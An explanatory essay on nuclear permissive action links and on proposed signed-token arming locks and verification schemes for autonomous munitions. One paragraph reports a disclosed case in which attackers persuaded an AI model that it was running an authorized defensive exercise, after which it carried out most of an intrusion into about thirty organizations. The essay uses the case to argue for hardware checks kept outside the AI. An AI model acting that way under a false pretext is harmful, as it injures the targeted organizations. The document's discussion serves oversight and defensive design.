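# Arming codes and cryptographic locks for conventional autonomous munitions

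## Nuclear arming codes and what they were built to prevent

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock in a nuclear weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. Conventional autonomous munitions are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack a target without further human action. Similar locks might stop them from attacking without a current human command. Some people think armed forces should fit such locks, some think the locks would be too burdensome in a conventional war, and others think a valid code would be little evidence that a human was in control.

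The nuclear locks are the obvious precedent, and a good part of their history is public.

### Why the United States locked its own weapons

By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons at the bases of its NATO allies. Allied pilots would fly the aircraft, and American soldiers kept custody of the bombs. Late that year, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons, inspected the sites with Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, retells Agnew's memory of one stop, where German fighter-bombers stood on the airfield loaded with nuclear bombs. Agnew asked the young American soldier guarding them what he would do if the German pilots ran out to take off and nobody had told him they were allowed to. The soldier was unsure, and Agnew advised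 him to shoot at the bombs.

The committee also questioned whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of bombs on allied aircraft, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a reprint of a National Security Archive text. President Kennedy wondered the same thing, according to the National Security Archive, and he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way.

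Kennedy's order came on 6 June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Attached to it is a memo by Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, which is more informative than the order itself. Wiesner separated four things that a lock might be for, each harder to engineer than the one before:

1. guarding against a single "psychotic" individual;
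2. meeting the legal and political requirements of US control;
3. preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or actual combat;
4. making sure that an organized group or a foreign power that seized a weapon could not use it.

Wiesner thought existing measures already met the first aim, at least in part. For the third, he promised only that the available equipment would "certainly deter" unauthorized use. The fourth could not be met in 1962 because it required a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock, and that needed more research.

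Kennedy nevertheless chose the widest of the five proposed programmes. It covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces, and would cost about $23 million, with installation to finish in August 1964. The narrowest would have cost about $3 million and covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. The next spring, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority.

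### From three digits to twelve

The first locks were mechanical. Some covered the socket for an arming plug, a removable part that the weapon needed in order to arm. Others blocked an electrical circuit or a space that firing components had to enter. Electromechanical switches, grouped into lettered categories, came later. The Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes these switches as supplements to "administrative controls", meaning the guards, custody rules and procedures already in place for each weapon.

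| Type | Code length | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 or 5 | Two people could each hold part of the code |
| CAT A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles; the crew plugged in a portable device to enter the code |
| CAT B | 4 digits | Control from an aircraft cockpit; crews could check the code, relock the weapon or change the code; later models limited the number of tries |
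| CAT C | 6 digits | Longer code with limited tries (many accounts leave this category out) |
| CAT D | 6 digits | Several valid codes in one lock, plus codes for training and for disabling the weapon; permanent disabling after tampering |
| CAT F | 12 digits | Longer code; also disables the weapon after tampering or too many wrong entries |

Limiting the number of tries protected against guessing more than adding digits did. A code of *d* digits has 10^*d* possible values, so *n* different guesses succeed with probability *n*/10^*d*. For example, the chance of success with five guesses is 1 in 2,000 for a four-digit code and 1 in 200,000 for a six-digit code. Without a limit, a thief with enough time could guess either code.

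Codes leak, and people who know them move to other jobs. Rekeying addressed this by changing the code that a lock accepts, which made the old code useless without anyone having to replace the hardware.

The most important change for large numbers of weapons came with CAT D, whose locks each accepted any of six different six-digit codes. Planners could load one code into a whole group of weapons and a different code into another group, then unlock the first group with a single transmission while the second stayed locked. In principle, one weapon could belong to several groups at once. But one leaked code exposes a group instead of a single weapon.

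### Picking a lock and bypassing it

A thief can defeat a PAL either by finding the code or by bypassing the lock and reaching the arming circuit another way. Long codes and limits on the number of tries only make the code harder to find; they don't prevent a bypass.

PAL designers treated bypass as the harder problem from the beginning. In a January 1961 memo, Agnew proposed putting a small decoder in a relatively inaccessible part of the weapon, with a cable running to a connector that the crew could reach. The decoder would interrupt critical arming circuits until it received the right signal, and an intruder would have to take the weapon apart to get at it. The earliest PALs in service were easier to bypass because they sat on the weapon's electrical circuits where a skilled person could wire around them. Designers later buried PALs deep inside the weapon.

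Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory gave up on an indestructible lock and worked instead on a weapon that would disable itself if anyone tampered with the PAL. By 1964 they had shown that the approach worked, and the CAT D and CAT F designs used it. A disabled weapon had to go back to the factory for reassembly. The scientists wanted to stop even a thief who had the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory but not the code.

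The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* distinguishes two ways to disable a weapon in the modern stockpile. An active protection system senses an attempt to reach critical components and damages them automatically. A command disablement system works only when a person triggers it. Neither system is installed on every weapon.

Officials make limited claims for these controls. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says PALs "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts, while the Department of Energy's *Use Control* uses the phrase "precluding or delaying". Delay is very useful when a guard force is on its way, and the Pentagon requires any action necessary to regain control of a lost nuclear weapon immediately. Delay is much less useful when nobody is coming, which is one reason the capture of cheap munitions is a harder problem.

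### Devices against accidents

Nuclear weapons also contain safety devices that prevent accidental detonation. People easily confuse these with permissive action links (PALs) because some of them also wait for a coded signal. Safety devices have to withstand fire, crushing, lightning and stray current, while a PAL has to withstand a person who is trying to defeat it and can adapt when an attempt fails.

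Plummer and Greenwood's *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* counts 32 accidents involving US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused even a partial nuclear detonation. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs separated from it. One bomb's parachute opened, exposing its sensors to conditions close to those of a deliberate drop, and the bomb landed with little damage. Engineers had assumed that a fire would leave a weapon harmless because solder would melt and circuits would break. Plummer and Greenwood call some of these assumptions "grossly misleading" because a burned circuit board behaves unpredictably.

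Later designs surround the parts needed for detonation with a barrier that keeps out electrical energy. Energy can get through only by way of gates called strong links, normally two in series. Sandia Lab News (2013) compares the arrangement to a vault in which each strong link opens its doors only when it receives its own signal. This "unique signal" is a pattern of pulses, often 24 events long, that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Most strong links allow one try and lock if any event in the sequence is wrong.

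One of the two signals expresses human intent. A person must enter it, and the weapon may not store it. The other usually comes from a sensor that detects signs of the expected flight, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. Fuzes in conventional munitions contain simpler sensors of this kind. The weapon also has a weak link, a part that it needs to detonate and that fails early in an accident. A typical weak link is a capacitor that melts in a fuel fire before the strong links fail.

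Designers use two strong links to meet the Defense Department's requirement that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in an accident stay below one in a million. Analysis and tests support a failure probability of about one in a thousand for a single strong link. Two links give 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ only if their failures are independent, so designers use a different mechanism for each.

The unique signal does not establish that the person entering it is authorized to do so. In the Sandia report *The unique signal concept for detonation safety in nuclear weapons*, the signal's purpose is an "unambiguous communication of intent to detonate", and a thief could have that intent too. The patterns are usually unclassified, whereas a PAL code has to be secret to work.

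### Resistance, delay and eight zeros

The military did not want PALs because officers resented the suggestion that the nation could not trust them and feared that the locks would make weapons less reliable (Bellovin, 2004). The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. They found the existing arrangements for custody and control satisfactory, according to the OpEdNews reprint's summary of their paper. Officials changed the name from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link" because "permissive" sounded less restrictive.

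Wiesner answered concerns about reliability by pointing out that the devices were simple and that, in an emergency, headquarters could give the combination to the American custodian in the field, restoring exactly the readiness that existed before. This reassured commanders but was also a concession, because the protection depends on who holds the code. Once the custodian has it, the same lock still stops the allied pilot but no longer stops the custodian.

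According to Bellovin, the generals finally accepted PALs because the locks let them place tactical nuclear weapons near the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

Deployment was nevertheless slow. In 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, the Secretary of Defense learned that many tactical nuclear weapons had no PAL. Fitting PALs to them took two more years. In 1981, about half of the US nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

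The Navy went without coded controls for decades because weapons at sea were unlikely to be captured and were not in foreign custody, and because a submerged submarine might not receive a code. Submarine crews relied on launch procedures that required several keys and the participation of most of the crew. The Navy added coded controls in the 1990s, and a crew now needs an authorization code from outside the submarine to launch.

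The history of coded locks on land-based missiles is still disputed. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that in August 1963 the Pentagon put off a decision on PALs for Minuteman, its new intercontinental missile, until it had a feasibility report. Minuteman did get a coded enabling step, in which the crew had to unlock the missile electronically before their launch keys would work. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later wrote that the code was 00000000 until 1977, and that the Air Force had chosen it because it worried more about delaying a launch than about an unauthorized one.

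The Air Force denied this to the House Armed Services Committee, saying that such a code "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014). Blair (2015) answered with documents, including the unclassified technical manual of June 1973, which shows the panel with its eight switches at zero and gives this as their normal setting. The manual's launch checklist has no step for entering another code, so a crew member just turned the enable switch. The March 1978 manual does have a step for entering another code.

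Blair has the stronger case, and his evidence goes beyond his memory of the digits. He also quotes the 1977 history of Strategic Air Command, the Air Force command that ran the missiles. The command wanted to let one crew member sleep on duty, partly so that it could manage with fewer crews, and it needed a technical safeguard to replace the second person's oversight. So it set out to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by "removing the launch enable code" from the centre and sending it with the launch order instead. By the command's own account, then, earlier crews had the code beside them, so it could not have stopped a crew that had decided to launch, whatever the digits were.

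### Positive and negative control

Positive control means that a weapon works when the proper authority orders it to, and negative control means that it does not work otherwise. Insiders also call these two requirements the always/never rule. *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, uses "positive control" in this sense but calls negative control "nuclear surety". Narang uses "negative control" and names the permissive action link (PAL) as its most commonly cited device. Official documents often use "positive control" to cover both requirements.

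The two aims conflict because each condition required for arming adds a way for the weapon to fail. Wiesner noted that a weapon would not be operable if the code did not arrive from higher headquarters. He called this a communication and management problem that could be simple or very complex, depending on which level of command held the codes.

Today's Minuteman force uses several measures to ease the conflict between preventing unauthorized launches and ensuring authorized ones. A launch takes votes from two separate two-person crews, so one crew cannot launch alone. Several launch centres can also override one that tries to block an authorized launch, and an aircraft can launch the missiles if the crews below are out of action. These measures require many crews, dedicated links and constant training. But Blair told Burr that for much of the nuclear era the balance leaned "much more strongly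 toward always".

PALs also protect weapons mainly before the decision to use them. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes them as protection for warheads in transit and storage, within a system focused on preventing any use before the president first authorizes it. Once the code has been sent, the lock adds little protection for the weapons it opens. According to the article, the danger of unauthorized launch is greater after a first limited strike, when commanders need flexibility and the president still needs tight control.

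### Codes, keys and signatures

Releasing a U.S. nuclear weapon involves two messages. The authorization message is the order, and it includes proof that it came from the president or another proper authority. The enabling message contains the code that opens the lock. The codes that a president carries identify the president and do not open any PAL. PAL codes are fairly widely distributed, though not to the commanders of individual weapons, while authorization codes are much more tightly held. Someone could therefore have either the order or a working PAL code without having the other.

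A PAL code is a shared secret, like the combination of a bicycle lock. The sender must know the code, and the lock must contain a means of checking it. Anyone who learns the code from the sender, from the lock, or in transit can open the lock.

A digital signature removes part of that weakness. The commander's equipment creates two mathematically linked numbers, a secret key that it keeps and a public key that technicians load into the weapon. To approve an order, the equipment combines the secret key with the exact text of the message to produce a third number, the signature. The weapon uses the public key to check that the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even one character has been changed. The public key cannot produce signatures, so a captor who reads it out of a weapon cannot write valid orders, as long as the underlying mathematics holds and the secret key stays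 secret.

A valid digital signature proves that the holder of a key approved a particular message, but not that the holder was the right person or that the approval is still current. An old signed message will still pass the check unless it includes a time limit or serial number that the weapon also checks.

Weapons engineers had built a prototype PAL with public-key cryptography by 1998 but had not deployed it. One possible obstacle is the length of a digital signature. Extremely low frequency radio, which reaches submarines under water, carries about one bit a minute after error correction. At that rate, a twelve-digit code of about 40 bits takes 40 minutes to send, while a common modern signature of 512 bits would take about eight and a half hours. The difference is negligible on an ordinary data link.

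### Why nuclear weapons could carry locks

Nuclear weapons were unusually easy to lock. There were few of them compared with conventional munitions, and each was valuable enough to justify its own lock and guards, and a return to the factory if the lock disabled it. Two screened people had to be present whenever anyone had access to one. Each weapon spent most of its life in storage or on alert at a known place, where a custodian could enter, check or change a code without enemy interference.

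The order to use a nuclear weapon also already had to come from the top of the chain of command. Wiesner relied on this in 1962 when he argued that a combination could be sent wherever a "go code" could, and that without some way to send a go code there was no control to preserve. The lock added a few digits to a message that the forces already had to receive. They did not have to build a new network or ask permission for decisions that a lieutenant had previously made alone.

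Even some nuclear weapons did not fully meet these conditions, which made the locks harder to use. Submarines lacked the reliable link and went without PALs for decades. Some older warheads had no room in their firing systems for modern strong links. Wiesner's crash programme had no specific hardware for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield missile that he called a particularly difficult problem because it was small and troops might carry it far forward.

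## How an arming lock for an autonomous munition would work

Conventional munitions already contain devices that block arming to prevent accidents, but these devices don't check whether anyone has authorized an attack. An arming lock would add that check to the arming sequence.

### The existing arming chain

A fuze sets off a munition's main charge. Part of it, the safe-and-arm device, keeps the warhead from detonating until the munition is a safe distance from the people who launched it. In a mechanical design, a barrier separates a small amount of sensitive explosive from the less sensitive explosive in the warhead, and a detonation can't pass until the barrier moves. Many electronic designs have no barrier. They contain only explosives that need a very strong electrical pulse to detonate, and the device arms by charging the circuit that delivers the pulse.

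Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off by accident. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024) recounts that Second World War fuzes introduced the requirement that arming depend on two independent physical conditions, which engineers call environments. The US fuze safety standard, MIL-STD-1316, still has this rule. Revision E (reproduced by Integrated Publishing) requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent unintentional arming on its own. A different environment must release each feature, and at least one of these environments must occur after the munition starts to move. An artillery shell, for example, can use the shock of firing and the spin the barrel gives it.

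In *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board*, Chris Janow, then the board's chairman, explained that reviewers read "independent" strictly. The failure or subversion of one feature must not affect the other, and velocity and acceleration don't count as different environments. Electronic fuzes need three breaks in the path of the firing energy. Two are switches that close and stay closed. The third must keep switching on and off to build up the firing voltage, so if it jams in either position, the weapon stays unarmed.

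The standard also limits the probability of accidental arming to one in a million before launch, one in 10,000 before the munition leaves the launch tube, and one in 1,000 before it reaches a safe distance. NATO's counterpart is STANAG 4187, whose current version dates from June 2022. Ostar-Exel and Picinic (2026), in *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems*, report that Revision F of the US standard, from 2017, is still in force and that work on Revision G has started.

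A stolen shell fired from a stolen gun undergoes the same shock and spin as one fired with authorization. Designers could not replace either of these arming conditions with a code, because a code is not a physical effect of launch. The standard also forbids fuzes that someone can arm by hand after assembly. An authorization would therefore have to be a third condition, alongside shock and spin.

### Release consent and its limits

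Weapons that hang from aircraft already need something closer to permission. MIL-STD-1760, as the Department of Defense (2003) summarizes it, covers the electrical and fibre-optic connections between an aircraft and its "stores", a term that includes bombs and missiles. One of these connections carries a signal called release consent. According to Tonex, a training company, the signal ensures that a store accepts a hazardous command, such as one to arm its warhead, only when it has authorization to do so. The Federation of American Scientists' *BRU-57 System Performance Specification*, which describes a bomb rack, lists release consent separately from the data connection. A false data message would therefore not be enough by itself. (MIL-STD-1760 also has a signal called "interlock", but it only shows the aircraft whether a store is attached.)

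Bomb racks are also a model for how a lock should behave when permission ends. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-2088B* describes a safety interlock that returns to its safe position when there is no longer intent to release the weapon or the rack loses power. The department also forbids an interlock that latches itself in the armed position, and moving the interlock there must not release the bomb.

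Release consent works through a cable that disconnects when the weapon drops. This is fine for a bomb that lands within a minute or so, but less useful for a loitering munition, which flies over an area looking or waiting for a target and then crashes into it. Much can change during that flight, and a lock in the launcher can no longer stop the weapon. Nuclear bombers also had separate locks in the weapon and the aircraft. Bellovin's page at Columbia University describes B-1 crews on alert whose weapons had their PALs unlocked before takeoff, while a coded switch in the aircraft prevented release until an authorization code arrived.

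Some fuzes accept an arming command in flight. In the design that Janow's board preferred, partly to protect friendly troops under the shell's path, the fuze senses the launch and unlocks, then waits for a command to arm and detonate at the chosen point. The U.S. Army's *JOTP-054, Joint Ordnance Test Procedure* (2019) gives guidance for fuzes that arm on a low-voltage electrical signal, and a newer procedure, JOTP-057, covers remotely controlled fuzes for lethal drones. NATO planned to ratify a counterpart, STANAG 4809, in September 2026. The stated subject of these documents is safe design. An arming lock would need the same kind of remote command, plus proof of who approved it.

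### The authorization token

The proof would be an authorization token, a signed message that permits specified munitions to arm within a specified area and period. A commander might approve the following token for 24 loitering munitions.

| Field | Value | What the munition compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions | Serial numbers 601 to 624 | Its own serial number |
| Area | A rectangle of 6 by 4 kilometres | Its estimated position |
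| Time window | 14:00 to 14:40 on a stated date | Its own clock |
| Target class | Armoured vehicles | The class that its AI software reports |
| One-use number | 318 | The highest number it has accepted |
| Software version | Fingerprint of the approved software | Fingerprint of the software it has loaded |
| Signatures | Any two of three named officers | Public keys that technicians loaded earlier |

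The serial number and the one-use number are the most trustworthy comparisons because the munition stores both values itself. The clock is nearly as good, since one that drifts by 20 parts per million is off by only about 52 seconds after 30 days. Position is less trustworthy because it depends on navigation signals that an enemy may interfere with.

Target class is the weakest field. The lock cannot identify a target itself, so it can only compare the class in the token with the class that the AI software reports. If the token authorises armoured vehicles and the software misclassifies a tractor as one, the tractor passes the check.

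The software fingerprint is a short number that a standard procedure computes from the whole program, including the AI model. Changing any part of the program changes the number. A match shows that the munition loaded the version the commander approved, but not that this version recognizes targets well.

Requiring several signatures protects against a stolen key or a single rogue officer, but it also makes it more likely that too few signers will be available. Suppose each officer is reachable with probability 0.9, an enemy has stolen any given officer's key with probability 0.01, and these events are all independent.

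| Rule | Enough officers reachable | Enemy holds enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 90% | 1 in 100 |
| Both of two officers | 81% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any two of three officers | 97.2% | About 3 in 10,000 |

The example uses a two-of-three rule because it is better than a single signer on both counts. But the advantage shrinks if all three officers keep their keys in the same headquarters, where one raid or one compromised computer could expose them all.

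### From approval to a closed interlock

The interlock is a physical break in the munition's arming or firing circuit. A security chip controls it. This chip is separate from the AI computer, which flies the munition and recognizes targets. An authorization would pass through these steps:

1. Staff fill in the token, and the commander approves it.
2. Two officers each check the text and sign it with their own secret keys.
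3. A radio link, or a cable at the launcher, carries the token to the munitions.
4. The security chip in each munition checks that both signatures are valid and come from different officers.
5. The chip compares the remaining fields with its own values.
6. If everything matches, the chip closes the interlock. The fuze still has to sense a proper launch and reach a safe distance before the warhead can arm.

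The chip has to check a token's signature before it changes anything in its memory. Otherwise, a forged token with an enormous one-use number could raise the chip's stored number, and the chip would then reject every genuine token that followed.

Designs for much of the electronics already exist. *Cryptographic system for secure command and control of remotely controlled devices* (Weinstein, Zagami and Weader, 2021) describes a patented module for small guided weapons. One processor handles the radio, another handles encryption, and a third sits between them and checks each incoming command before it reaches the weapon's control system. Each weapon gets a key for a single mission when it is deployed, and messages can carry a counter. A forward observer can receive a separate key and take over control.

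The patent differs from the token design in an important way. Its module authenticates individual commands to a weapon that someone is steering, so the sender and the weapon share a secret. An autonomous munition may receive no further commands after launch, and the token therefore has to state the limits in advance. With digital signatures, the munition needs only public keys to check it. (How to get the right keys into thousands of munitions is a separate problem.)

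### Why the AI computer should not control the interlock

The simplest lock would be a few lines of code in the AI computer that check the token and then send the arming command. But a bug, a bad update or an intruder could make the program skip the check and send the command anyway. If the AI computer instead has no connection that can close the interlock, a fault in its software can't arm the weapon without a valid token.

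Fuze engineers already make a version of this argument with numbers, multiplying the probabilities of independent failures as designers do for a nuclear weapon's two strong links. Redington cites Army guidance that puts the failure probability of software and microprocessor logic at around 100 percent, so that analysts don't have to trace every path through a complicated program. If the software is backed by hardware that fails one time in a million, the combined failure probability is 1 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶. An authorization check in the software would add nothing, because all the protection comes from the hardware.

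The 100 percent figure is a deliberately pessimistic convention, not a measured failure rate. The calculation covers only accidents, but a lock must also withstand deliberate attack, so the case for separation is stronger for a lock than for a safety device.

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that to guard against deliberate attacks, the check on authority should sit outside the AI system, ideally in hardware that the system does not control. He cites an AI developer's disclosure in November 2025 that attackers had persuaded its model that it was running an authorized defensive exercise, and that the model had then done most of the work of intruding on about thirty organizations. The example applies only partly to munitions that use image recognition, because attackers can't persuade an image-recognition program with a false story. But an enemy can feed it misleading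 images, and a check that relies on the same program could fail too.

The security chip also needs trustworthy inputs. If the AI computer calculates the munition's position and passes it to the chip, a fault in that computer can defeat the area check even when the chip works correctly. Janow's fuze review board allowed sensor data to pass through a guidance computer on the way to the fuze only if the computer did not modify them. If it processed the data, the computer itself became safety-critical, and certifying it was "expensive and cumbersome". *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) extended the principle to any part that designers can't isolate from the safety features. Such a part counts as part of the fuze and must meet the fuze standard.

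Keeping the lock on a separate chip is also practical. Developers will want to update the AI software often, and a small chip with one job can stay the same when they do. The commander only has to approve the new software's fingerprint in the next token. Civilian engineers are starting to use similar designs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) mentions an NVIDIA platform that can use separate hardware to quarantine an AI agent if it tries to leave its confined workspace.

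### Replay, relocking, abort and records

The one-use number prevents an enemy from recording a genuine token and using it again. After accepting token 318, a chip rejects every token numbered 318 or lower. It has to keep the last accepted number when the power goes off, or a restart would make old tokens usable again.

After accepting a token, the chip has to keep checking the conditions. If the munition leaves the area, the chip opens the interlock. If it returns before the window ends, the chip can close the interlock again under the same token. When the window ends, the chip erases the token, and arming requires a new one.

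Relocking an electronic fuze requires both opening a switch and draining the stored charge, because the fuze may already hold enough to fire. Janow's preview of Revision F included a provision for draining the charge as quickly as operations allow after the fuze's operating life ends or the fuze fails. A mechanical barrier that has already moved may not be able to return, in which case the interlock has to be in the firing circuit, where it can still prevent detonation.

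An abort message cancels a token early. It needs a signature too, because otherwise an enemy could disarm every munition in range with one transmission. It makes sense to accept an abort from any one of the three officers, even though arming takes two, because a mistaken abort only wastes an attack, while a mistaken authorization may kill someone.

The lock should also be fail-closed, which means that a missing or doubtful authorization leaves the weapon disarmed. (Confusingly, a fail-closed lock leaves the electrical switch *open*.) Loss of power, a stopped clock or an uncertain position would each leave the weapon disarmed. A disarmed munition still comes down somewhere with its explosives on board. The lock only prevents unauthorized detonation, so designers need a separate plan for recovering the munition or making it safe on the ground.

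Finally, the system should record each token, its signatures, every refusal and its reason, and every opening or closing of the interlock. A successful attack destroys the munition's copy of these records, so headquarters has to keep the tokens it issues, and munitions should transmit their records when they have a link. The records would help investigators establish whose keys approved an attack, but not who was responsible for it. Blycha and colleagues similarly argue that technical authorization of a civilian AI agent does not establish whether someone validly granted the authority or who bears legal responsibility.

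### What each kind of lock can check

The token design combines several locks that designers could also use separately. Each one covers a different part of the problem.

| Lock | What it checks | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Enable code | Whether the secret value is correct | Who entered it, whether the order is still current, and where the munition is |
| Hardware interlock | Whether a set signal or physical condition is present | Who caused the signal and whether they had authority |
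| Geofence | Whether the estimated position is inside a stored boundary | Whether the position is accurate, and who is inside the boundary |
| Expiring token | Whether the right keys signed these exact limits, and whether the time and other fields match | Whether the signers understood the situation, and whether it has changed since |

A presentation to NDIA, a US defence industry association, lists hazards of unmanned weapons, including losing the weapon to the enemy, an enemy taking control of it, inadvertent firing and "erroneous target discrimination". The locks could help with the first three, but not with a munition that picks the wrong target inside its authorized area.

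Arming codes and locks also cannot detect that a correctly identified target has stopped being a threat. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) warned that a weapon without direct human control could strike a target that was no longer hostile, whereas a person might have noticed the change and held back.

### Twenty-four munitions and forty minutes

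Suppose the two officers sign token 318 and operators launch all 24 munitions shortly before 14:00. The lock would respond to different events as follows.

| Event | What the security chip finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The valid token arrives at 14:02 | Every field matches | The interlock closes in each munition inside the area |
| An enemy retransmits the token at 14:20 | The chip has already accepted number 318 | The chip rejects the copy; munitions already armed under the original stay armed |
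| A delayed token first reaches munition 617 at 14:43 | The number is new, but the window has ended | Munition 617 stays locked |
| Munition 611 drifts out of the area at 14:25 | The position no longer matches | Its interlock opens; the other 23 munitions are unaffected |
| Someone changes the end time from 14:40 to 18:40 | The signatures don't match the altered text | The chip rejects the token without looking at the other fields |

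Each munition keeps its own record of the numbers it has accepted, so munition 617, which missed the original transmission, would accept an enemy's replay of the token at 14:20. This is usually harmless, since the officers did authorize 617 to arm at that time, but it is a problem if they have since changed their minds.

Suppose an officer learns at 14:15 that a column of refugees has entered the area and sends a signed abort. Every munition that receives it erases token 318 and rejects later copies. Munition 617 misses the abort as well, so it still accepts the enemy's copy at 14:20, and its interlock can stay closed until 14:40. Any other munition that accepted the original token but missed the abort could also stay armed until then, 25 minutes after the officer tried to stop the attack.

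## The case for fitting arming locks

Supporters of arming locks mostly argue by comparing locked munitions with unlocked ones. It is bad if a locked munition stays armed for 25 minutes after an officer tries to stop it, but an unlocked one that missed the abort would stay armed until it hit something or ran out of power. A lock only has to be better than a weapon that any thief can fire or that a software fault can set off, and an imperfect lock can meet that standard.

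Supporters started from different worries, though, and their proposals differ a good deal as a result.

### Weapons that expire

In June 2014 the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with three army divisions' worth of American equipment, including helicopters and M1 Abrams tanks. It paraded the weapons and later used them to take the Mosul Dam from outgunned Kurdish forces. The United States then bombed its former equipment and sent more weapons to the Kurds. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, responded that year with *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* in Scientific American.

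Despite the title, the mechanism he described in most detail is more like a subscription than a kill switch. Any weapon with onboard electronics would have an expiry date, after which it would work only if it received a coded "renew" signal, secured with digital signatures, from one of several satellites. Renewal would be routine unless the weapon had been stolen. This is a better design than an off signal, because a thief could keep a weapon working by shielding it from an off signal, but shielding it from the renewal signal would make it expire.

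The renewal interval determines how long a stolen weapon keeps working. With a 30-day interval, a thief gets at most 30 days of use, and 15 on average if thefts are spread evenly over the interval. ISIS took the dam about eight weeks after Mosul fell, so a 30-day interval would have disabled weapons captured in Mosul before then, provided nobody in ISIS could bypass the lock in the meantime. A loitering munition can be launched the same afternoon it is stolen, so its interval would have to be only hours long. But short intervals also make the rightful owner more likely to miss a renewal and lose the use of the weapon.

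Zittrain expected the objection that a lock might fail, or that an enemy might hack it and disable an army's weapons. He pointed out that tanks start without an ignition key because crews can lose keys in battle, and armies have preferred some unauthorized use to stranded tanks. He answered that keys are "the best technology of 1949" and that signed signals are much better. This is only partly convincing, because although a crew can't lose a digital signature and an enemy can't forge one, the signal carrying it may still fail to arrive.

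He also considered who should control renewals. The simplest choice is the government that receives the weapons. The supplier could keep control instead, though many buyers would then go elsewhere. The most ambitious option is the UN Security Council. Vetoes would usually prevent it from acting, but it might agree to disable weapons held by a group like ISIS that was already under an arms embargo.

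### Physical keys and glass boxes

Zittrain's lock protects against theft, but it would not stop a weapon still in its owner's hands from attacking without a human decision. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) were concerned with this second problem in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want limits on military robots. The two physicists had in mind a treaty that bans weapons from selecting and attacking targets on their own but allows remotely operated weapons. But the same drone could do either, and switching might take only a change of software setting.

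Under their proposal, every attack needs an accountable operator and an accountable commander, who may be the same person. Codes identifying them could be stored in physical keys that they must control at all times, and the weapon would not operate without the keys. The operator might have to take one unmistakable action to select a target, if there is any ambiguity, and another to start the attack. The commander must have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, and must otherwise hold fire.

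The keys can block an attack, but most of the technical proposal is about proving afterwards that a human ordered it. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, explains why he thinks advance checks are "virtually impossible". Armed forces would not let foreign inspectors read their weapons' software, and even if they did, they could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left. So inspectors would check individual attacks after the fact:

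1. The console records the video and data that the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identity codes from the keys.
2. When the operator orders an attack, a tamper-proof recorder at the console stores the time and a hash of the recording. The hash is a fingerprint of the file, like the software fingerprint in an authorization token. The hash and the time stamp together form a "use-of-force identifier".
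3. The console sends this identifier over the data link to a second recorder on the weapon.
4. The weapon's recorder detects the shot or launch, and stores its time and a hash of the weapon's own data.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organization periodically collect the identifiers and hashes. The armed force keeps the recordings.
6. Months later, the inspectors can ask for the recording of a particular attack and compute its hash again. If anyone has changed a single bit, the two hashes won't match.

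Gubrud and Altmann call the recorders "glass boxes" because their hardware and software would be public. An enemy who stole the whole database of identifiers would learn nothing useful, since nobody can reconstruct a recording from its hash. If inspectors found the console's identifier on the weapon, they would know that the two had been in contact. They would also check that the console's time stamp is earlier than the weapon's, as it must be if the operator's command caused the shot.

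The time check requires well-synchronized clocks. Suppose an operator's command precedes the shot by two seconds, and each clock drifts by up to 20 parts per million. After 30 days without correction, the clocks could disagree by 104 seconds, which is enough to reverse the recorded order of events. If technicians synchronize them an hour before the attack, the disagreement is at most about 0.14 seconds.

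More seriously, a matching hash shows only that nobody has altered the recording since the box computed the hash. A state could in principle seat someone at a console to press buttons while software chose the targets. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person issued a command, and Altmann wants researchers to systematically study possible methods of cheating.

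Loitering munitions fit this scheme badly because they destroy their own recorders. Altmann suggests that such a weapon send its data to the control station before impact, where equipment would compute and store both hashes. But the state under investigation would then hold both sets of evidence in one place, and the weapon would need a working link until shortly before it strikes. He lists the rules for these weapons among the unsolved problems.

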